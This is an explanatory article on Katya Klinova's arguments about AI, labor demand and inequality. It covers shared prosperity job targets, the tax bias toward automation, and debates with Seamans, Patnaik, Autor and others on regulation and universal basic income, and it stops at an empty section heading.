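# Katya Klinova's interviews, talks and op-eds on AI, labor and inequality

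## Who Katya Klinova is and the economics behind the argument

Katya Klinova works on artificial intelligence (AI) and economic development at the United Nations. Before that she led the labor and economy programs of the Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit coalition of technology companies, civil society groups and academic bodies that develops responsible-AI practices. In talks, interviews and opinion pieces, mainly from 2020 to 2023, Klinova argued that companies building AI share responsibility for how their products affect the supply of good jobs. She thought the usual advice, for workers to retrain and governments to strengthen safety nets, left out the people who decide what kind of AI to build.

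### From Google to the Partnership on AI

Klinova studied applied mathematics and computer science, then went to work in Silicon Valley. According to a Partnership on AI staff biography, her work at Google included launching early AI services and winning users for them around the world. She looked back on those years in October 2021 in *Responsible AI Economics with Katya Klinova & The Partnership on AI*, an episode of the podcast How AI Happens. As a new graduate, she had believed that access to computing and information would be one of the great equalizing forces. After about a decade, computing was much cheaper, but worries about inequality had grown, including in countries that economists had counted as development successes. In San Francisco, where she lived, a very rich technical elite lived alongside people in desperate poverty.

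Klinova went back to school to learn what was wrong with the theory. She took a master's degree in international development at Harvard and studied how AI might affect the growth prospects of poorer countries. Her answer on the podcast was that people had gained cheap smartphones and free online services as consumers, but many had gained little as producers because the labor market was splitting into well-paid jobs for a few and precarious ones for many others.

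At the Partnership on AI (PAI), Klinova founded the AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative, which studied how to steer AI toward better access to good jobs, and a program on the working conditions of data workers, who label, check or produce the data that AI systems learn from. PAI's make-up matters to how she put her case. She told How AI Happens that PAI had over 100 member organizations, more than 60% of them human rights groups, labor organizations and academic bodies. Companies held a majority on the board, however. Seven of the thirteen board members that PAI listed during Klinova's time there came from Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The other six came from the American Civil Liberties Union, the advocacy group PolicyLink, the MacArthur Foundation, two universities and PAI itself.

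Klinova's approach suited an organization that had to keep both Amazon and labor groups involved. Many AI companies had published principles promising that their technology would benefit everyone, and Klinova took the promise literally. It describes what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. She pointed out on the podcast that technological change has rarely worked that way. She asked what it would take to keep the promise, rather than asking companies to withdraw it. The weakness of this approach is that it depends heavily on companies wanting to keep their word, although Klinova also criticized tax systems that tax labor more heavily than capital and so reward firms for employing fewer people.

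### Work at the United Nations

Klinova now heads AI for humanitarian and development action at UN Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's Innovation Lab, which helps UN agencies test new methods and expand the ones that work. Her main project is DISHA (Data Insights for Social and Humanitarian Action), a partnership of aid agencies, technology companies and foundations. It uses AI to analyze data from satellites and phone networks, for instance to map storm damage or the movement of displaced people. The lab's annual report for 2025, *Scaling What Matters* (2026), credits DISHA with helping responders identify urgent needs up to six times faster.

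Since the move, Klinova has spoken publicly mostly about this work. On June 26, 2024, she spoke for Global Pulse in a UN Economic and Social Council session on humanitarian assistance (UN Digital Library, 2024). When the Philippine operator Globe joined DISHA as a data provider, she said in a statement published by Developing Telecoms that trends in telecom data, if used responsibly, can add to what first responders know.

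Klinova and Botti-Lodovico argued on the OECD's AI blog that markets alone have never spread the gains from new technology widely. They wrote that spreading those gains after the Industrial Revolution took regulators, the labor movement and public spending on safety nets. They wanted governments to pay for lasting public infrastructure so that humanitarian AI projects could get past the pilot stage.

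The second piece is a personal essay for the Windfall Trust, a group Klinova advises that works on how societies might share the wealth from AI. In it, Klinova argued that three common hopes for poorer countries are insufficient. New AI services may spread, but markets often fail to bring the latest technology to the poorest places. Consumer prices may fall, but cheap goods do not build roads or housing, and smartphones are already common in villages without sanitation. Rich countries or companies may redistribute their gains, but they would have to stay willing to share even as the recipients' labor may count for less. Klinova therefore called for "pro-development AI", systems that people in lower-income countries help to design for their own problems.

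How much this adds depends on how capable AI becomes, as the essay acknowledges. If AI can soon do nearly all economically useful work, poorer countries will mainly need access to it, a share of the wealth, and someone to direct it at their problems. A system that can discover drugs will not necessarily be used on diseases of the poor if nobody can profit from the cure. If progress stays uneven, these countries will also need capabilities that nobody is building for them, such as tools that raise productivity in informal services, where much of their labor force works. Klinova suggests judging such tools by how productive people and AI are when working together in service jobs. She had asked AI developers for the same kind of measure in 2021. In both pieces, though, the demand that AI companies answer for their effect on jobs has become secondary, and the main appeal is to governments, funders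 and development organizations.

The 2021 material draws on *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021), a paper Klinova wrote with the University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek. The table lists the paper alongside her main appearances.

| Date | Audience | Format | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | AI researchers | Conference paper with Korinek | Assess a system's effect on labor demand throughout its development |
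| 2021 | Economists | Talk and discussion | Companies should measure, disclose and improve their effect on good jobs |
| October 2021 | AI developers | Podcast interview | Set goals for people working with AI, instead of for AI that matches people |
| 2021 and 2023 | Policymakers | Brookings Institution, including a 2023 op-ed | Treat AI's effect on jobs as something policy can steer |
| 2024 or later | Governments and funders | Article with Botti-Lodovico | Pay for infrastructure that brings AI to humanitarian work |
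| 2024 or later | AI policy readers | Essay for the Windfall Trust | Build AI for the needs of lower-income countries |

### How automation creates jobs, and when it fails to

Automation has taken work away from particular people for two centuries without leaving most people out of work. Klinova gave the standard explanation on How AI Happens. When a machine takes over a task, some workers lose their jobs. Because the machine is much more productive, the product becomes cheaper or better, or entirely new products become possible. Customers who pay less spend the savings on other things. The businesses that sell those things hire, and the displaced workers can find jobs there.

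The chain depends on the second step. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, used the term "so-so technologies" for automation that displaces workers while raising productivity very little. Their example was automated customer service, which most callers consider worse than the human agents it replaced. Klinova's was the self-checkout kiosk. The shop saves some money on wages, but prices hardly fall and the service does not improve, so customers have little extra to spend elsewhere. They also spend their own time doing the cashier's work, unpaid.

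The size of the gain affects how many jobs can be created elsewhere. Suppose a supermarket chain pays 100 cashiers $30,000 a year each, or $3 million in total, and replaces them with kiosks. If the kiosks cost $2.9 million a year, the chain saves $100,000, which could fund about 3 such jobs elsewhere once somebody spends it. If the kiosks cost $1 million, the chain saves $2 million, enough for about 67 jobs. The same 100 people lose their jobs in both cases. This calculation leaves out jobs in making and repairing kiosks, and it generously assumes that the whole saving ends up as wages. Even free kiosks would release only enough money for 100 jobs, so replacing all the lost jobs usually requires something more, such as higher sales at lower prices or new kinds of work.

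Acemoglu and Restrepo make the same point using the wage bill, the total that employers pay for labor. It equals value added (what an industry's output is worth after subtracting the inputs it buys) multiplied by the labor share, the part of that value that goes to workers. Automation raises value added and lowers the labor share. If value added rises from $100 to $102 while the labor share falls from 60% to 57%, the wage bill falls from $60 to about $58. In their model, mediocre machines therefore threaten wages and employment more than highly productive ones, which can raise value added enough to leave workers as a group better off.

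Acemoglu and Restrepo's model also supports Klinova's remark in her interview that AI researchers are using the best brains to economize on "the world's most abundant resource, which is human labor". The gain from automating a task depends on the wage of the worker replaced. Replacing scarce, well-paid workers saves a lot and tends to raise the demand for labor, but where workers are plentiful and wages low, the saving is small and labor demand may fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may be why automation seems to have gone better for workers in aging countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States. A fall in labor demand is an even greater worry for the poorer countries that Klinova studied at Harvard.

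New tasks are the other force that has kept people employed. Computers removed some clerical work and created jobs in software development, database design and computer security. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how automation and new tasks affected labor demand in the United States. From 1947 to 1987, automation reduced it by about 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by about 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. Over those thirty years, the gap left labor demand about 10% lower than it would otherwise have been.

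Klinova relied on this finding to answer people who say that lost jobs always come back. She told the podcast that they would have been right about the first four decades after the war but wrong about the next three. The numbers are good but indirect evidence of a change, because Acemoglu and Restrepo did not count new tasks. They took the change in each industry's labor share, removed the part that wages and the cost of capital could explain, and treated what remained as automation if it was negative and as new tasks if it was positive. Klinova also went a little further than the data when she said that labor demand "can be declining overall". The US wage bill per person grew by 2.5% a year in the first period and by 1.33% in the second, with almost no growth after 2000, which is serious for workers but is stagnation rather than decline. The series also stops in 2017, before generative AI,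 so the idea that AI will continue the pattern is a forecast.

### What follows for people who build AI

Klinova told How AI Happens that automation had lifted incomes and living conditions around the world, and that the point was "not that you want to avoid all kinds of automation". She objected to automation that brings little gain at a time when billions of people still need jobs.

Klinova and Korinek turned this economics into a procedure that an AI developer could follow without training in the subject. The developer answers seven questions: which workers the system displaces, who gets new work because of it, what happens to demand for the company's product, what happens to the company's suppliers, competitors and related businesses, and how wages adjust in the end. Klinova and Korinek tried the procedure on two cases. They concluded that customer service chatbots would probably increase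 inequality, and that driverless grocery delivery would do less harm to low-skilled workers because many displaced drivers could move to packing orders.

On the podcast, Klinova urged developers to aim for tools that complement workers, making them more productive and more valuable instead of replacing them. This is called augmentation, and according to the paper, it can destroy jobs too. If a tool lets each worker produce 10% more per hour, the firm can make the same amount with roughly 10% fewer people. Their jobs are safe only if the firm cuts its price and customers respond by buying a lot more. So a company that advertises its product as augmenting workers has not yet shown that it helps them.

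Klinova and Korinek compared lost livelihoods to pollution to explain why developers should take responsibility for them. A factory that emits carbon does harm that its prices do not reflect, and it has a duty to cut emissions even where no law or tax makes it do so. A company whose product destroys jobs likewise leaves families, communities and taxpayers to bear the losses. The comparison is weak in one respect, because nobody wants carbon emissions for their own sake, whereas saving labor is often what makes a technology useful. The same product can also harm one group of workers while making goods cheaper for everyone else. Klinova and Korinek accepted that the effects are hard to estimate, especially when they spread through trade and supply chains, but thought developers should still consider them.

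They also considered a case outside their framework. If AI ever made all human labor redundant, they wrote, preserving labor demand would no longer work as a way to share the gains, and the developers of those systems would have to find another. For the nearer future they focused on jobs, because most people have little to sell besides their labor. Their seven questions help assess whether an AI product is likely to raise or lower demand for labor, but not by how much. In another 2021 proposal, for shared prosperity targets, Klinova asked companies to quantify that effect.

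## Measurable job targets for AI companies, and economists' objections

Shared prosperity targets are commitments by AI companies, which outsiders can check, to create good jobs and not destroy them. Klinova and her colleagues set out the idea in the Partnership on AI's *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity* (2021), an agenda they wrote with a steering committee whose members included Acemoglu, Korinek, the policy director of the AFL-CIO union federation and staff from OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft. Most of the agenda is open questions. The Partnership knew of no company that had turned its published principles into verifiable targets, and it had no finished metric.

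Klinova discussed these ideas with economists at two webinars of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. At the first, on January 20, 2021, the MIT labor economist David Autor presented a report on the future of work, and Klinova and Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, responded (GovAI, *David Autor, Katya Klinova & Ioana Marinescu on the Work of the Future*). PAI had released the agenda by the second webinar, which the university's events listing dates to June 21, 2021 (OxTalks, *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*). Klinova presented the agenda with Stephanie Bell, a PAI researcher and its lead editor, and Robert Seamans of New York University commented (GovAI, transcript of *Stephanie Bell and Katya Klinova on Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*).

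### What the targets would count

Klinova told the June audience that the targets would track how many good jobs there are, what they pay, how good they are to work in, and who gets them. A simple total would miss differences in job quality and in who gets the jobs. Klinova and Korinek imagined a technology that replaces 1 million good jobs with 3.5 million that pay the same but are precarious or dehumanizing, and thought it would be hard to call that a gain for workers. New jobs may also require a degree that the displaced workers lack, or appear in another country.

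The targets were partly a response to marketing. Any company can say that its product augments workers, but targets would let a company whose tools do help workers prove it. In January Klinova described a patented wristband for warehouse staff that buzzes when the wearer puts an item in the wrong bin. It could make people more productive, but it could also record every movement and bathroom break. She argued that employers offer bonuses partly because they cannot see how hard people work, and that if they could see everything, they could drop the bonuses and punish anyone who falls behind.

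The count would begin with the company's own hiring and pay, broken down by type of worker so that executive salaries do not hide what happens to everyone else. The Partnership on AI also wanted to include suppliers, because a company can raise its average pay by outsourcing low-paid work. Suppose an AI firm employs 80 engineers at $150,000 a year and 20 data labelers at $30,000, for an average salary of $126,000. If it moves the labeling to a contractor, the average rises to $150,000 although nobody has had a raise. The Partnership wanted to include customers too, since a developer's main effect on jobs may come from what its customers do with the product. Developers have some control over that through licenses, product design and refusals to sell.

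The indirect effects spread further, through prices, customers' spending and competitors. An online retailer can keep paying out the same share of its income in wages while shops it never dealt with lay people off. PAI warned that these distant effects are the hardest to trace and often the largest.

### Where the carbon analogy fails

Klinova modeled the targets on corporate climate policy, a comparison PAI credits to an October 2019 talk by Acemoglu. She argued in June that nobody can say exactly how one company's investment will change the climate, yet people agreed to track carbon emissions as a stand-in. She wanted a similar stand-in for jobs, ideally as easy to understand as the "free range" label on eggs.

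A month earlier, Sanjay Patnaik of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had asked Klinova how one company could possibly measure its effect on a whole economy. She answered, in Brookings' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on the Economy* (2021), that a carbon footprint is also an approximation. At some point, she said, people decide that an effect is too far down the chain to count, as with Scope 3 emissions.

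Scope 3 is an awkward example. In carbon accounting, Scope 1 covers a company's own emissions, Scope 2 those from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 those from the rest of its value chain, including customers' use of its products. Many companies report Scope 3, and it accounts for most of an oil company's emissions because customers burn the fuel. AI developers are in a similar position. If customers' layoffs weren't counted, a chatbot maker with a growing staff could claim to be good for jobs. PAI's agenda avoids this by including customers and comparing only the more remote effects to Scope 3, but PAI still has to decide how to handle those remote effects, which may be larger than everything the agenda counts.

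A deeper problem with the analogy is that a company can't measure its effect on jobs as directly as its carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, and a company can calculate its emissions from the fuel it burned. Its effect on jobs depends on how many there would have been otherwise. Suppose a firm with 100 customer service agents buys a chatbot and has 80 agents a year later. Its payroll records can't establish whether the chatbot eliminated or saved jobs. The chatbot eliminated 20 jobs if the firm would otherwise have kept all 100 agents, but it saved 20 if a rival would otherwise have taken so much business that only 60 agents remained.

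Carbon accounting also has this problem, mainly with offsets, such as payments to leave a forest standing. An offset is worth something only if somebody would otherwise have cut down the trees. PAI wanted companies to become "good jobs positive", a claim that also depends on what would have happened otherwise.

Disclosure could still be useful without a net total. Companies can report wages by pay band, what their contractors pay, and how many people their customers employ before and after adopting a product. People could at least use these figures to question a tool that is said to augment workers but whose buyers keep laying people off. Klinova said in June that finding a metric both substantive and intuitive was what kept her up at night. She said corporate carbon targets had taken two decades to gain momentum, and she did not think there would be that much time with AI.

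### Seamans's evidence

Seamans, a former senior economist for technology and innovation on President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, called the initiative important and ambitious. He pressed Klinova and Bell on measurement, saying it is much easier to call something measurable than to measure it, and Klinova agreed.

Seamans was more hopeful than Klinova about what AI companies were already doing. With the economist James Bessen and others, he had asked AI start-ups what their products were for, allowing more than one answer. Most named better predictions or decisions, managing and understanding data, or new capabilities. Automating routine tasks and cutting labor costs were not among the top answers. Seamans took this as early evidence that firms were using AI more to augment people than to replace them.

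The survey is weak evidence about jobs because it records what sellers say they are trying to do. A customer can use better predictions to employ fewer analysts. Start-ups also have a commercial reason to talk about new capabilities rather than layoffs, and PAI had proposed the targets because it did not trust such descriptions.

In other research, Seamans, Edward Felten and Manav Raj had scored US occupations by their exposure to AI and compared the scores with ten years of employment and wage growth. Employment and pay had grown faster in high-income occupations that were more exposed, while employment had grown more slowly in low-income occupations that were more exposed. These are correlations from before generative AI, but they support Klinova's concern that AI could help some workers while leaving others worse off.

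Companies might not adopt job targets voluntarily. About 60% of the start-ups that Seamans and Bessen surveyed said they had ethical AI principles, more than Seamans had expected. Start-ups that worked closely with a large technology company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon were much more likely to have them. Seamans suggested persuading the large companies first, in the hope that smaller ones would follow. But a company risks almost nothing by stating principles, whereas a jobs target could expose its best-selling product as a destroyer of jobs. The survey shows that many start-ups will adopt principles, but PAI thought the industry had failed to move beyond them.

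Seamans also thought customers could apply pressure, as they do when they pay more for eggs from well-treated hens. Bell replied that the evidence on whether people will pay more to help workers is mixed. Another difficulty is that the buyer of workplace AI is usually an employer, who may want lower labor costs.

### Taxes, research money and government purchasing

If voluntary targets are not enough, governments could tax technology that replaces workers. Seamans opposed this because nobody can tell in advance whether a technology will displace or complement labor, so the tax would be based on a guess and would distort investment. He wanted governments to deal first with broader trends such as industry concentration and falling union membership, and he preferred self-regulation by companies to government rules. He thought government's role was to bring companies, workers and customers together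 to agree on principles.

Seamans extended the argument to robots that August in a Brookings article, *Tax not the robots*. He pointed out that even defining a robot is difficult, so a tax might hit some industries harder than others regardless of what happened to their workers. He also cited studies in which firms that adopted robots went on to employ more people, including one of Canadian firms by Dixon, Hong and Wu. But a firm with robots may grow by taking business from competitors without them, whose workers then lose their jobs, so the finding does not settle what happens to workers overall. Klinova and Korinek's framework includes questions about competitors for this reason.

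Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo reached a different conclusion in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020). In their model, the best policy is to correct the taxes on capital and labor, which Seamans also favored. If governments cannot fully correct them, smaller reforms could raise employment by 1.14% to 1.96%, and an additional tax on automation would help. Automation that firms find barely worthwhile adds little to productivity but still displaces workers, so society loses little by discouraging it. A tax office would still have to identify which tasks fall into this category. Ahn (2024), in *Navigating the future of work*, proposed taxing companies that deploy AI and robots capable of autonomous decisions, and thought this might require giving robots legal personhood. Seamans's difficulty remains under that proposal, because a system that makes its own decisions may displace many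 workers or none.

Klinova largely accepted the objection. She said it was "scary" to tax a technology because it seems likely to displace labor, and Bell agreed that a tax aimed specifically at AI would distort investment. In May, though, Klinova had told Patnaik that regulators could base taxes and other policies on the data companies disclosed under the targets. The two positions are consistent if companies measure the effects on labor before regulators tax them, but then the tax depends on the metric that nobody had yet built.

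In June Klinova preferred public research funding. Governments pay for much of the basic research that companies later turn into products, so they could lay the groundwork for technologies that complement workers. Someone would still have to predict which research will do that, but a mistaken grant does less damage than a mistaken tax because everyone else can carry on with their work. The bigger limitation is that governments could fund new lines of research but could not outspend the companies. PAI's agenda put US government spending on AI research in 2019 at around $1 billion outside defense and $4 billion within it, while large technology companies were spending tens of billions of dollars a year.

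Seamans made the most practical suggestion when he asked whether more firms would adopt the framework if government bought only from those that had. "I would love that," Klinova replied. An official choosing between two products had little information except websites claiming that each one augments workers, and with the framework, that official would know what disclosures to request. Procurement needs less precision than a tax because the buyer only has to compare bidders. Such a rule would also make the targets much less voluntary for any company that wants government contracts, which is an odd result for a supporter of self-regulation to propose.

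### If there is no work to share

Targets for good jobs assume that people will still be needed to do them. Korinek, who moderated both webinars, questioned this assumption each time. In January he said that AI might surpass people in nearly every domain within the next few decades, and that employers might then have as little use for workers as travelers now have for horses. Work would still exist but pay almost nothing. If an hour of labor earned two cents and staying alive cost a dollar a day, he suggested, people could not live on their wages even if they worked 24 hours a day.

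Autor considered this future relatively distant. He estimated that more than two-thirds of the jobs Americans held in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. New technology also takes decades to spread. Long-haul trucks stay in service for a couple of decades, so even an excellent driverless truck would not replace drivers quickly. He expected the main problem for the next decade, and perhaps the next few, to be how income is distributed among people who work.

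AI has since advanced much faster than that outlook suggested. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in 2026 that the abilities models need for AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Korinek had already shortened his timeline by September 2025, when he told Sablik (2025), in *Anton Korinek*, that AI had become very powerful within one decade instead of the couple he had expected. His best guess was that the leading AI companies were "not too wrong" about the dates they were announcing. He wanted governments to plan for several scenarios, including radical ones.

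METR tests what AI can do but does not measure how many jobs it has replaced. Autor's point about slow adoption could therefore still hold, especially for work that involves machines and buildings. It is less convincing for office work, where companies can run new software on the computers they already own. In 2026 it is no longer safe to assume that decades remain to prepare.

The January panel also disagreed about universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no requirement to work. Autor called it "the answer at the moment to a problem we don't have". He thought that American voters would dislike paying people who did not work, and that work gives people identity and relationships as well as money. Marinescu agreed that better jobs should come first, and supported higher minimum wages and stronger unions. But she argued that many US benefits go only to people with jobs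 and so would fail just when work disappeared, while UBI would cover everyone.

Marinescu also answered the complaint that UBI wastes money on the rich. If average income is $50,000, a 20% income tax can fund a $10,000 payment to each person. Someone earning $20,000 pays $4,000 in tax and gains $6,000 overall, while someone earning $200,000 pays $40,000 and loses $30,000 overall.

Klinova objected that if machines do all the work, their owners no longer need anyone else to keep producing. Everyone else would depend on those owners remaining willing to share, generation after generation, and would have little political power to insist. Autor compared this to countries that live off oil or diamonds, which tend to be badly governed because a small group can seize the source of income. Marinescu suggested wealth taxes to spread ownership before that point. Klinova's worry is reasonable, but people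 who lost the power to strike could still vote. Retired people in many democracies live largely on public pensions, and politicians court them. But retirees are a minority supported by a working population that expects to retire too, so their example is only partly reassuring.

In 2021 Klinova also had practical doubts about redistribution. She told the June webinar that even the boldest UBI proposals offered about $10,000 to $13,000 a year. At Brookings she pointed to San Francisco, which still struggled with homelessness even as spending on it kept rising. She thought international payments were even less likely. She had seen self-order kiosks at a fast food restaurant in South Africa, where unemployment was 29% before the pandemic. If a technology developed in California removes jobs in South Africa, no system exists to tax the gains and send them to the workers who lost out.

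Bell thought it would be easier to persuade some companies to accept slightly lower profits than to achieve large-scale redistribution. Bell may have underestimated competition, since a company that gives up profit to preserve jobs can lose business to one that does not. Klinova argued that preserving work for now was in the AI industry's own interest, because rapid job losses could cause enough anger to stop technological progress. She accepted that people's livelihoods might eventually have to stop depending on employment.

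By August 2023 Klinova was willing to prepare for that possibility. In a Brookings op-ed, she and Korinek suggested a "seed" UBI. It would start very low and stay there as long as workers prospered, then rise automatically if large numbers of them were displaced or their share of national income fell. They described it as insurance, to accompany efforts to steer AI toward good jobs.

This is consistent with what Klinova said in 2021. She had never opposed UBI, and had told Patnaik that people in a country with such a weak safety net needed a floor of support. She objected to letting AI destroy jobs and counting on redistribution to repair the damage. The seed version also partly answers her concern about power, because voters would pass the law while employers still need them, though a later government could repeal it.

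The trigger could also fail, because labor's share of income includes the salaries of executives and AI engineers. That share could hold steady, keeping the payment small, while ordinary workers' part of it shrinks. Funding is another problem. Korinek told Sablik that roughly two-thirds of income, and probably more of tax revenue, comes from labor. A UBI that grows as wages shrink would therefore need other taxes, and he suggested taxing consumption first and eventually the capital behind the AI systems. Even if funded, a national scheme would pay nothing to the South African workers replaced by the kiosks.

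## The case put to policymakers at Brookings, 2021 and 2023

At Brookings on May 20, 2021, Klinova argued that governments influence how AI develops even when they leave AI companies alone, because tax and immigration rules already affect which machines are worth building. Her interviewer, Sanjay Patnaik, directs the think tank's Center on Regulation and Markets. He raised many of the worries a regulator might have, but no serving official took part.

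Klinova thought regulators were hearing too often from Silicon Valley that technological progress is unstoppable, a message she called self-serving. It implies that the companies building AI need not do anything differently and that governments can only prepare people with retraining and cash payments. She supported retraining but said it could not keep up if the total demand for labor kept falling. If 100 displaced workers compete for 60 openings, better training may change who gets the jobs, but 40 people will still be without one.

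### Taxes that favor machines

Klinova told Patnaik that the effective US tax rate, meaning what people and firms pay after deductions and allowances, was 25% on labor and around 5% on capital. If a worker will do a job for $100 and an equally good machine costs $110, the worker is cheaper before tax. After tax, the worker costs the firm $125 and the machine $115.50, so the firm buys the machine and saves $9.50. The government collects $5.50 instead of $25, a loss of $19.50. Together they are $10 worse off, the extra cost of the machine before tax. At these rates, any machine that costs between $100 and about $119 before tax is cheaper than the worker only because of the tax difference.

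Her figures roughly match those in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, who estimated the tax on labor at 25.5% to 33.5%. The higher figure includes welfare benefits that people lose when they find work. They put the tax on equipment and software at about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after a 2017 reform let firms deduct the full cost immediately. Klinova used the low estimate for labor and the most recent one for capital. But "capital" was too broad, because firms paid a higher rate on buildings.

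The example above also simplifies by adding each tax to the price. In the paper, the labor tax is a share of the employer's total cost, so at 25% a worker who keeps $100 costs about $133. The capital tax applies only to the return left after the machine's yearly loss of value, so a 5% rate adds less than 5% to the machine's cost. Both corrections widen the gap, which helps Klinova's argument.

It is less certain that the gap causes too much automation. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that the best rates would be about 18% on labor and 27% on capital, and that adopting them would raise employment by 4%. The result depends on how sharply people cut saving and investment when capital taxes rise. The three economists assumed that the supply of capital falls by 0.65% if investors keep 1% less of their returns. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick cited estimates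 of 6% to 14%. Another economist, Robert Hall, suggested that the best capital tax would be around 10% if supply were extremely responsive. Restrepo replied that the employment gains held up when they assumed a stronger response.

Zwick also pointed to evidence from earlier tax breaks for equipment. Two studies of local labor markets found that employment stayed the same or rose. A third study found that firms buying more equipment employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. These findings support Klinova's concern about inequality more than they support the idea that the tax code reduces the total number of jobs.

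### Visas, trucks and a kiosk in South Africa

Klinova made a similar argument about immigration. Rich countries are aging, and when they admit few foreign workers, employers face shortages and pay inventors to replace labor. The United States could issue 50,000 visas to truck drivers, she said, or companies could spend billions automating trucks. Automation would end the shortage, but it would also eliminate the jobs of 3.6 million American drivers and many more abroad. She admitted that trucks were perhaps not the best example, because automated ones might save lives. She thought the case was stronger for nursing and care work. Patnaik agreed and mentioned Japan, which restricts immigration and is developing robots to look after elderly people.

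Visas also have drawbacks for workers. New drivers compete with existing ones and may hold down their pay, and a poor country can lose nurses it paid to train. But a government can issue fewer visas the next year if the policy goes badly, while an invention remains available to employers everywhere.

That is why Klinova brought up the fast food kiosks in South Africa. With 29% unemployment, the country had plenty of people who could take orders, but she said a company that chooses a technology in California can then deploy it in 130 countries. *Steering AI for shared prosperity*, Klinova and Bell's brief for the UN, describes the same pattern of companies developing automation where labor is scarce and exporting it to where labor is abundant.

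Suppose a restaurant chain spends $50 million developing a kiosk, and each one costs $3,000 a year to run. Replacing Californian cashiers paid $35,000 a year could quickly repay the investment. Replacing a South African cashier paid $4,000 saves only $1,000 a year, which would hardly justify developing the kiosk. But once the savings in California have covered the development cost, the chain gains $1,000 a year from every kiosk it installs in South Africa.

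The kiosk is a good example of a machine that doesn't suit a country's needs, but it can't explain why South Africa's unemployment was so high. An exporting factory may have to automate because its foreign competitors have, but a restaurant in Johannesburg doesn't compete with one in California. The South African government could therefore tax or restrict kiosks without putting exports at risk, although customers might pay more for their meals.

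### Patnaik's objections

Patnaik doubted that regulators could steer technology well, since they would need perfect foresight. He said nobody could have predicted all the uses of smartphones. Klinova replied that governments that think they are staying out of the way have already made choices through their tax and immigration policies, and that those choices encourage too much automation.

This is a good answer to the claim that doing nothing is neutral. Correcting the tax gap also requires no predictions about particular inventions. Acemoglu made this point in Brookings' summary of *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, saying that removing the distortion leaves automation decisions to the private sector. Patnaik himself suggested leveling the playing field and then seeing where technology goes, and Klinova agreed. But she also wanted governments to discourage some uses of AI and support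 others, which does require predicting their effects.

Patnaik also worried that regulators would block a technology that destroys jobs at first but creates new ones two, three or eight years later. Klinova accepted the danger but did not really answer the objection. She said she only wanted to "tip the scale" away from excessive automation, but a light touch would only limit the harm from mistakes, not make them less likely. Lawrence Katz, who also commented on the tax paper, gave the example of driverless trucks. They might initially replace drivers and save little money, yet faster and cheaper freight could later let farmers sell perishable food in distant cities, creating jobs in logistics and short-haul driving. A regulator judging the trucks by their first few years would miss those later jobs.

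When Patnaik asked who decides how much automation is excessive, Klinova said this was "the big question" her team was trying to answer. She would look at how much a technology raises productivity, whether it weakens workers' bargaining power, and whether it pushes risks onto them. She said regulators could discourage the obviously bad cases, such as self-checkout, and encourage the obviously good ones. Patnaik found this persuasive and gave another bad example, bank phone menus that make customers do work the bank used to pay for.

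In economic models, automation is excessive when a firm uses a machine for a task that people could do at a lower cost to society. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that if other taxes stayed as they were, the best automation tax would be 10.15%, so that firms automated a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than that. Katz doubted that tax officials could tell which tasks a given piece of software replaces. Zwick expected companies to relabel their purchases, just as they already hire consultants to reclassify parts of new buildings for faster tax deductions.

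Klinova's approach avoids some of these problems because it deals only with extreme cases. But most AI products fall between the extremes, and where a product falls can change. For example, a phone system that wastes callers' time may become useful when the company installs a better model.

The last objection, which came partly from the audience, was that countries such as China and Russia would develop AI without restraint and get ahead of democracies that regulate it. Klinova answered that a rival's dangerous choices are no excuse for making the same ones. Top AI researchers are scarce, she said, and many want to work on something beneficial, so a country with better goals can attract them. She added that the United States was "shooting itself in the foot" by making it hard for such researchers to immigrate.

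Attracting researchers may help a country lead in AI, but it doesn't protect a factory whose foreign competitor automates and cuts its prices. Katz cited a French study by Aghion and others in which automation increased employment, even for less-skilled workers, in industries that faced international competition but not in others. Limiting automation in export industries could therefore reduce employment. The objection matters much less for checkout, food service and care, where customers usually can't buy from abroad. Most of Klinova's examples come from these services, so she could have given Patnaik this answer, which would have been stronger than the one about talent.

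### The 2023 op-ed

In *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity*, Klinova (2023) was more open than she had been two years earlier about how hard it is to predict whether a type of AI will raise or lower demand for labor. Large language models can do both. She called this difficulty a "well-founded" objection but replied that governments should still examine the incentives that push companies toward replacing workers.

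She and Korinek took this further in their Brookings op-ed of August 17, 2023. They wrote that the theorem behind the market's "invisible hand", to which some people would leave the outcome, does not hold for technological change. In its standard form, the theorem describes how well competitive markets use existing technologies, but it doesn't establish that companies will invent the technologies that serve society best.

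Their main complaint was about AI governance frameworks, the checklists and standards that organizations use to assess an AI system's risks. As far as they knew, neither the frameworks that standard-setters and international bodies were writing nor companies' "responsible AI" practices covered risks to labor demand. A company could check that its hiring software treats applicants fairly without assessing whether its other products would reduce the number of jobs available. In 2021, Klinova had noticed a related gap in the European Union's proposed disclosure rules for AI used in employment. She welcomed the rules but wanted workers to have the power to contest an algorithm's decisions as well as learn about them.

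Klinova and Korinek also welcomed a White House request for suggestions on protecting workers from AI surveillance by employers, but they wanted rules that also covered the availability of jobs. Klinova and Bell had written that economists' warnings about AI and inequality "resonated with policymakers", but did not name any.

### How the Job Impact Assessment works

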